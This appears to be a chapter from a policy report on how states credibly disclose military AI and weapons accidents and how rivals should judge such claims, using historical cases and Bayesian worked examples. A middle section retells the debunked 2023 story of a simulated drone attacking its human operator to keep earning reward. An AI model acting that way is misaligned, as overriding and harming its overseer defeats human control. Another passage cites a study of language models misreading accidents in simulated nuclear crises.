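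The grounding lasted three months. It forced the Navy to rely on older aircraft to supply its carriers, and people living near the bases on Okinawa could see that the aircraft weren't flying. When flights resumed in March 2024, American officials said they knew which part had failed but would not name it in public. Japan's defence minister said he had received a detailed explanation that he could not share. He accepted it, but Okinawa's governor objected to the flights. The public could see that the military had been cautious, but only Japan's government was given evidence that the aircraft was safe again.

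Nobody suspected the United States of crashing its own aircraft on purpose, so the Osprey case is evidence about how a state can show care, not how it can prove innocence. Suspending a weapon is weaker evidence of innocence if an attacker would no longer need it. A state that wanted to destroy one ship and has done so can ground its drones for three months and lose very little. The rival should ask what the discloser could have done with the system during the suspension.

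It is harder for a state to show that it has suspended software. The Brennan Center reports that even basic information about which types of AI system the Pentagon is adopting is often hidden from Congress and the public, and a rival that has never heard of a system can't notice that it is gone. After the near miss with the Chinese ship, Washington could have switched off the chatbot without Beijing seeing any change. A state can sometimes suspend something visible that depends on the software. If an air-defence model has failed, for example, the army can park the battery's launchers in the open without missiles. For a chatbot, the state would have to rely on sealed logs that show no queries.

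### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

The United States and the Soviet Union showed restraint on a much larger scale in the autumn of 1991. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. On 5 October, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet steps, including the destruction of nuclear artillery ammunition. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, as Koch notes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*.

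Bush acted first and challenged Moscow to follow, so neither side had to wait for a treaty. But Gorbachev's quick reply is weaker evidence that costly signals work than it seems. Bush had taken up proposals that Gorbachev made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2016), and the savings mattered greatly to Moscow. Many of the American weapons had also lost their purpose, since short-range missiles based in West Germany would have landed in countries that were no longer enemies, so giving them up was close to scrapping a system already due for retirement. The gesture still helped because it gave Gorbachev a reason to withdraw Soviet weapons, which Washington feared might go missing as the Soviet Union fell apart.

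The promises were also politically rather than legally binding, and neither side could verify them, as Corin writes in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*. Washington implicitly kept the right to put the naval weapons back in a crisis, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. The two governments did begin talks that October on tracking each other's progress, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Leaders Approve Ways to Verify Arms Cutbacks*.

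Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, describe parallel promises as faster and a negotiated agreement as more durable. Gorbachev had proposed talks on a binding, verifiable treaty, but the United States was not prepared to hold them. American officials later accused Russia of not keeping some of its promises. Outsiders could not settle the matter, partly because the two sides had never exchanged figures for their starting stockpiles. A state that suspends an AI system can avoid this problem by immediately giving its rival a list of the units, locations and model versions involved, and inviting the rival to check it later.

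### Compensation and discipline

The United States paid compensation and disciplined officials after it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. It paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the three people killed, and agreed to pay $28 million for the building. In April 2000, the CIA, which had proposed the target, dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. China accepted the money but still rejected the American explanation.

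Beijing's reaction makes sense if it wanted to know whether the bombing was deliberate. Paying $32.5 million did little to show that it was a mistake, because a state that had bombed an embassy on purpose could have paid the same amount just as easily. Compensation matters more to families, who are owed it whatever the cause. The timing of payment also matters. In 1996, almost eight years after Iranians were killed on Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay their families $61.8 million as part of a settlement that ended Iran's case at the International Court of Justice. By then, the payment could do little to support what American officials had said in the first week.

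Punishing those responsible can separate an honest state from a deceiver more effectively, because a deceiver has to punish people who carried out its orders, and some of them might reveal those orders in revenge. But a government can pick junior officers who know nothing about the orders, as Pakistan may have suspected India did when it dismissed three officers over its stray missile. Recipients should therefore look at how senior the punished people are and what happens to them afterwards. In 1990, the US Navy decorated the former captain of the Vincennes for his time in command. The citation did not mention the Iranian airliner his ship had shot down, but many Iranians saw the medal as a reward for shooting it down.

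A state that punishes every mistake also discourages its officers from reporting the next one. It can reduce this problem by punishing people who alter a log or ignore a direct warning, while retraining those who make an honest error.

### Repairs, retests and a duty to report

A state can support its claim that a system malfunctioned by publishing the repair and inviting observers to test both the old version and the new one. If it had only pretended that the system malfunctioned, it would have to invent a fault that specialists would believe, and the tests would make that harder. Civil aviation offers a model for the retest. After a faulty flight-control system helped to cause two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, foreign regulators could test the repaired aircraft themselves instead of accepting the American regulator's judgement. Canadian and European regulators had their own pilots fly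 it in 2020 before they lifted their bans, and China held its own test flight in 2021. For a weapon, the state might let observers choose the test cases while its own crew operated the system.

A state gives up little when it accepts a standing duty to report. The difficulty comes later, when it has to admit an embarrassing failure or break its promise. The US and Chinese statements of September, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, set up a channel for AI incidents but do not oblige either side to use it. Either government could go further on its own, starting by requiring its forces to keep the necessary records, as CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends. Under that proposal, the officers responsible for AI safety would document system flaws and user mistakes, much as the armed services already report mishaps.

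A new government may not feel bound by its predecessor's promise. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem: most models of costly signals assume that a state's intentions stay the same, when in fact they change with its leaders. A duty that a legislature wrote into law would last longer than one a minister announced in a speech, because the next government would have to repeal it openly.

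### The understanding on human involvement

On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He left the scope unclear. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he referred once to "any military decisions" and once only to a "major military operation". An automatic battery that shot down a single drone would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

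China's published account is even vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but the article does not mention military decisions. China had already used that phrase in September, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*, so Beijing could later say that it had agreed to nothing new. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

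Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower agreement in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), by a retired US general, treats it as evidence of a growing international consensus. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* describes it as an easy agreement to reach, because national leaders were never likely to hand that decision to a machine. If so, the promise required them to give up almost nothing and revealed little about them. The 2026 understanding could be harder to keep, since armed forces already use automatic air defences and software that proposes targets faster than people can study them.

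A pledge like this binds a state only if others can detect a breach, and they can't tell from a missile in flight whether a person approved it. Even a person's approval may mean little because, as IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* points out, a human can formally authorise force after an AI system has already shaped the decision. In the Chinese ship case, the United States would have kept the pledge because people made every decision, even though those people were relying on a chatbot's mistake.

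Rivals could make breaches easier to detect by agreeing to log who approved each strike, when, and what information that person had. They could also tell from the logs whether an approval was a formality. For example, an officer who approves 240 targets in an eight-hour shift has an average of two minutes for each. The two governments would still have to decide whether two minutes counts as involvement. Domestic law could also help, because legislators and courts have powers to demand classified records and foreign governments don't. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reports that the US defence act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that Congress should set a legal minimum of human involvement more widely.

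The pledge may also make some failures harder to admit. Suppose an air-defence battery fires without anyone's approval and destroys a neighbour's cargo plane. Admitting this would be embarrassing even without the pledge, but with it the state would also be admitting that it broke its word, so it may prefer to claim that an officer fired the battery. The pledge also makes it less attractive for a state that attacked deliberately to blame its software. But because it discourages the true explanation as well as the false one, it does not help a rival tell an accident from an attack.

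### Whether penalties teach silence

One objection to every act in this section is that a sensible government will learn to admit nothing if an admission leads to suspensions, payments, dismissals and accusations of a broken pledge. In November 2021, South African scientists quickly reported a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron. Within days, many countries banned travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry compared the bans to a punishment for being good at detecting variants. Governments had a public health reason for the bans, but the next country to find something alarming could still conclude that waiting to report it would be safer.

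As with the loss of public trust, a state has reason to report a failure only if it expects less harm from reporting than from the risk of being caught. Suppose exposure would do 20 units of harm and has a 25% chance of happening, so the expected harm from silence is 5. The state will stay silent if the penalties for a prompt report do 8 units of harm, but it will report if rivals and legislators reduce them to 3.

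Aviation has encouraged people to report mistakes by reducing the penalties they face. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence for it. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. In 2001, Denmark made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Controllers filed about 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before, because they had previously kept most of their errors to themselves.

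States are harder to reassure than pilots, because no regulator can promise them lighter treatment. Nuclear inspections offer a partial precedent. In August 2004, South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium. The agency's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the United Nations Security Council. The board referred Iran in 2006, after an opposition group had exposed its hidden facilities. South Korea's prompt cooperation probably helped, but so did the tiny quantities and its alliance with the United States. New inspection rules had made discovery more likely, so the admission was not entirely voluntary.

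An attacker could also exploit lighter treatment by reporting the attack as an "accident" within the hour. Rivals can guard against this by making leniency depend on evidence, such as logs sealed before the event and a retest with observers, and by withdrawing it if the report turns out to be false. Leniency should reduce the embarrassment and the consequences of the broken pledge, but never the compensation due to victims. Under the November understanding, for instance, Washington and Beijing could agree that if one of them reports an unapproved firing within a day, it must suspend the system and explain the fault, but the other will not treat the pledge as void. If one hides a firing and the other discovers it, the other would be free to end the understanding.

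## Judging a disclosure made by another state

If leniency depends on evidence, somebody on the receiving side has to judge that evidence. This could be an intelligence analyst with secret sources, a minister with an hour to decide, or a journalist or citizen who has only the published statement. All of them can follow the same steps:

1. Establish exactly what the state claims and on whose authority.
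2. List the other explanations that could account for the event.
3. Work out what each explanation predicts.
4. Check the predictions against evidence that the discloser does not control.
5. Update the estimate of how likely each explanation is.
6. Choose a response that will do little harm if the estimate is wrong.

People often skip the first step because they think they already know what the claim is.

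### The drone that killed nobody

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's published highlights described a simulated test in which a drone had to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator giving final approval. According to the highlights, training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator, whose refusals stood in the way. The software developer Willison (2023) copied the passage to his blog on 1 June, and the story spread on social media.

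On 2 June, the society added a correction saying that Hamilton had misspoken and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, according to PolitiFact. Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reported that an Air Force spokesperson denied the service had run any such simulation. Anyone who had started by asking why the drone turned on its operator was trying to explain an event that never happened.

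The story also gained authority as it spread. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'* (2023) wrote that Hamilton said he saw a simulated test. In the society's highlights, "one simulated test saw an AI-enabled drone" receive the mission, which doesn't mean Hamilton watched the test. If the reporter relied on the highlights, misreading "saw" turned a second-hand story into an eyewitness account. Hamilton was also speaking at a conference, not announcing a finding for the Air Force.

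A denial needs equally careful reading. The Air Force's statement covered only its own department, not contractors or other services. The spokesperson called the remarks both "anecdotal" and "hypothetical", although an anecdote is usually about something that happened. Hamilton also had career reasons to withdraw the story whether or not it was true. Even so, the story was more likely a thought experiment, because the original passage named no programme, date or place that anyone could check.

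Official disclosures can be just as easy to misread. A state that says "we have found no order to ram your ship" is only reporting the result of a search, and hasn't made a claim about the cause, as it would by saying "the boat malfunctioned." A recipient should read the full text in its original language and ask whether the office that issued it was in a position to know. The Iranian aviation officials who first spoke about Flight PS752 may not have been in that position.

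### What each explanation predicts

Suppose one state's autonomous boat rams a neighbouring state's patrol vessel before dawn and injures two sailors. The boat's owner notifies the neighbour within 20 minutes and calls the collision a malfunction. It then supplies a log that shows a steering fault and matches a digital fingerprint deposited that night. It also recalls its 30 similar boats to port, but refuses to let the neighbour's experts inspect the one that hit the patrol vessel.

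The neighbour should list every plausible explanation, including a mistake by its own crew, and look for evidence that fits one better than the others. The sailors' injuries do not help identify the cause, because they fit all the explanations equally well.

| Explanation | What the neighbour would expect to find | Where it can look without the owner's help |
|---|---|---|
| The steering malfunctioned | An erratic course well before the collision | The patrol vessel's radar and cameras |
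| A third country jammed or hijacked the boat | Navigation trouble on other ships at the same time | Merchant ships' records |
| A local commander acted without orders | Commands from a nearby base, then confusion at headquarters | Intercepted communications |
| The owner's government ordered it | Preparations for the neighbour's reaction, such as ships leaving port | Satellite images |
| The patrol vessel's crew made a mistake | A late turn across the boat's path | The vessel's own recorder |

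The United States judged another state's disclosure badly in 1898, after the battleship Maine exploded in Havana harbour and killed more than 250 of its crew. Spain, which ruled Cuba, said the explosion had started inside the ship. Spanish investigators noted that a mine would normally have thrown up a column of water and killed fish, and that nobody had reported either. The United States declined a joint inquiry, and its own naval court blamed a mine. The two countries were at war within weeks. In 1976, a study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the explosion had probably come from inside the ship, though some later researchers disagree.

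Journalists can check some of these predictions with commercial satellite images and ship-tracking data. An attacker can fake some of this evidence too, for example by programming the boat to zigzag first, but would have to anticipate everything that other people might have recorded. Soviet officials controlled what foreign scientists saw of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, but they had no power over which way the wind had blown.

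### Putting numbers on the patrol boat case

The neighbour can then combine the evidence using Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to several items when written in odds. The neighbour starts with the odds of an accident against an attack that it would have given before hearing from the owner. It then multiplies those odds by a factor for each item, which is the chance of seeing that item after an accident divided by the chance of seeing it after an attack. All the percentages in this example are invented.

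| Evidence | Chance after an accident | Chance after an attack | Factor | Odds of an accident so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 1 (50%) |
| Prompt notice | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 (60%) |
| Log committed beforehand | 45% | 15% | 3 | 4.5 to 1 (82%) |
| Visible suspension of the fleet | 80% | 20% | 4 | 18 to 1 (95%) |
| Refused inspection | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 9 to 1 (90%) |

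Refusing the inspection only halves the odds because honest owners have secrets to protect too.

The 90% result assumes the pieces of evidence are independent. An attacker with a cover story would probably prepare the notice, the log and the suspension together, so seeing one would make the others less surprising. A rough correction is to treat all three as one piece of evidence and use only the largest factor, 4. The odds are then 4 × 0.5, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%.

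Even that may be too generous, because some attackers may prepare a full cover story. Suppose one attacker in ten does so and always supplies all three items, while the others supply each item less often, so that the percentages in the table stay the same. All three items then appear after about 10% of attacks, compared with 1.2% if the items were independent. They appear together after about 22% of accidents, so the combined factor is only 2.1. Once the refused inspection is also taken into account, the chance of an accident is 51%.

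The starting odds matter just as much. If the two countries have been close to war and the neighbour starts at 1 to 9, the same evidence has much less effect.

| Starting odds of an accident | Three items independent | Three items counted as one | One attacker in ten has a full cover story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 90% | 67% | 51% |
| 1 to 9 | 50% | 18% | 11% |

Sceptics who start at odds of 1 to 9 would need evidence with a combined factor of 81 to reach 90%. Evidence that the owner did not supply is most likely to bring them closer. If the patrol vessel's cameras show the boat swerving for ten minutes before the collision, and this is five times as likely in an accident as in a deliberate collision, the sceptics' estimate rises from 50% to 83%.

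These results are only as good as the guesses behind them. If the suspension deserves a factor of 2 instead of 4, the 90% falls to 82%. If two analysts choose the factors separately and then compare them, they can see whether they disagree about the log, the suspension or the starting odds. They should write down the starting odds before reading the disclosure, so that they do not adjust them to reach the answer they prefer.

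### How recipients misread signals

People often assume that harm was intentional, which psychologists call intentionality bias. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested this and two related biases in three large experiments. Groups were as biased as individuals, with or without a leader, and diverse groups did about as well as like-minded ones. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Kertzer and three colleagues, 2025) found that groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less after new information. A cabinet meeting is therefore a poor safeguard against a hasty first impression of another state's disclosure.

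AI advisers may make the same mistake. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Occasionally, the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model learned it was an accident. This happened in 18 games, and the rivals generally took the accidents as signs of the other side's character. The design probably encouraged this by reminding each model of the times its opponent had gone far beyond its stated intentions. But real recipients also remember betrayals, and an analyst who asks a chatbot to assess a disclosure should not assume it will consider whether the failure was an accident.

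Recipients may also give conciliatory acts too little weight. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, people took the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as a sign of hostility but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. Some of them might therefore dismiss the recall of the 30 boats but would take the dispatch of three more as a threat.

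Leaders sometimes trust private impressions more than public acts. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Yarhi-Milo studied how British leaders judged Nazi Germany's intentions and how the Carter and second Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union's. The study used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviews with former officials. The cases best fitted the explanation that observers inferred intentions mainly from what their own beliefs and jobs led them to notice, rather than from the adversary's costly actions or military strength.

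After meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote privately that "here was a man who could be relied upon" to keep his word. Members of his cabinet pointed to promises Hitler had already broken, but Chamberlain remained optimistic until Germany invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia in March 1939. A defence minister who sounds sincere on the phone after the boat collision could mislead in the same way, especially if the minister believes a false account from subordinates.

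Personal meetings sometimes helped leaders judge another state. Meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped President Ronald Reagan recognise the significance of Soviet concessions that required sacrifices. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw such concessions too, but still believed that the Soviet Union wanted to expand. A leader's impression is more useful if someone else can compare it with the other state's actions.

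Yarhi-Milo found that intelligence services, by contrast, inferred intentions from the weapons they could count. In April 1938, British military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but war began in September 1939. After the boat collision, a naval intelligence service might similarly give too much weight to the number of boats near the border and too little to the log.

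People also dismiss a disclosure just because it comes from a rival, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon call reactive devaluation in *Hawkish Biases*. A recipient may justify the dismissal by pointing out that the discloser benefits from being believed. But an honest state would benefit too, so this does little to distinguish an accident from an attack. The recipient should instead ask whether an attacker could have produced the same evidence. It can also ask whether it would accept that evidence from an ally.

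Trying to see the event from the rival's perspective is a less reliable remedy. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran a survey experiment in China and the United States and found that taking the other side's perspective often led people to favour escalation. Someone who imagines how threatened a rival feels may conclude that the rival had a good reason to attack.

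Costly signals may not persuade doubters either. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly signals mostly persuaded people who needed the least reassurance, so opinions moved further apart. A government that accepts another state's disclosure may therefore face a public more divided than before the evidence came out.

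Most of these experiments tested ordinary citizens, but there is reason to think the results apply to officials too. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate how much the two groups differ. In another study, members of Israel's parliament also disagreed about how credible costly signals were. Their judgments varied with their foreign policy views, not their military or political experience, so consulting someone with more experience may not help a state judge a disclosure.

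The discloser can contribute to the misunderstanding. Kahneman and Renshon, quoted in Econlib (2015), write that people with harmless intentions tend to think those intentions are obvious, so they do too little to reassure others. An honest government might send a two-sentence notice and see no need for more. The recipient should ask for the missing information before treating a sparse disclosure as a sign of guilt.

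### Responding when the judgement may be wrong

If the neighbour wrongly believes the owner, the attacker escapes punishment and may strike again. If it wrongly disbelieves the owner, it may retaliate against a state that meant no harm. Another attack would expose the first mistake, but the second can stay hidden because retaliation makes the owner hostile, which seems to confirm the original suspicion.

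The best response depends on how likely an accident is and how much harm each mistake would do. The losses in the following table are in invented units. The guarded response is to keep patrols two kilometres from the boats, add an escort ship, and demand more evidence by a set date.

| Response | Loss if it was an accident | Loss if it was an attack | Expected loss at 90% accident | At 50% | At 11% |
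|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 0 | 20 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 17.8 |
| Guarded response | 2 | 8 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| Strike the boats' base | 40 | 5 | 36.5 | 22.5 | 8.9 |

With these losses, the guarded response is best whenever the chance of an accident is between about 7% and 86%. Ministers who disagree about whether the chance is 51% or 67% can therefore still agree on the response. A strike makes sense only if they are almost certain the incident was an attack, and even then they lose little by waiting a day for more evidence, unless another attack is imminent.

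Precautions can create dangers of their own. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the US frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. Iraq apologised and called it a mistake, but did not let American investigators question the pilot. Washington, which favoured Iraq in its war with Iran, accepted the explanation. The US Navy then made it clearer to captains that they could fire before an attacker did. This protected ships better against another attack, but probably also made crews readier to fire at an aircraft they had misidentified, as the crew of the Vincennes did the following year. Keeping the patrols farther from the boats is safer because it gives both sides more time to notice a mistake.

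### Effects on the next disclosure

The recipient's response also affects how much it can learn from future disclosures. In the boat example, a prompt notice had a factor of 1.5 because states sent one after 60% of accidents and 40% of attacks. If penalties discouraged honest states from sending notices after more than 40% of accidents, the factor would fall to 1, and a notice would no longer help to tell an accident from an attack. The same would happen if recipients believed every notice, because attackers would send more of them, and the factor would reach 1 once they did so after 60% of attacks.

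The neighbour can avoid both problems by acknowledging the notice without accepting the explanation. Its reply might read:

> We received your notice 20 minutes after the collision, and it helped our commanders avoid a hasty decision. Two of our sailors are injured. We have confirmed that your boats are back in port. We have not yet decided whether the collision was an accident. You have refused an inspection, so please send the steering commands for the ten minutes before impact, by noon on Thursday. We will compare them with our radar track. Until then, our patrols will stay two kilometres from your boats and sail with an escort.

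In this reply, the neighbour credits the owner with what it has verified and names evidence that could still change its mind. An honest owner can probably supply the steering commands without opening the boat to inspectors. An owner that had attacked deliberately would have to invent commands that match both the deposited fingerprint and a radar track it has not seen. If the commands match both, the neighbour should withdraw the escort and publicly explain why, because other states will be watching to see what a state gains by disclosing honestly.

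The neighbour should also record its estimate and check it when more facts emerge. Its record can then show whether it is too trusting or too suspicious. For example, if only six of ten disclosures it rated 90% likely to be true turn out to be true, it has been too trusting. A single government may see too few cases to learn much from its own record, so allies could pool theirs.
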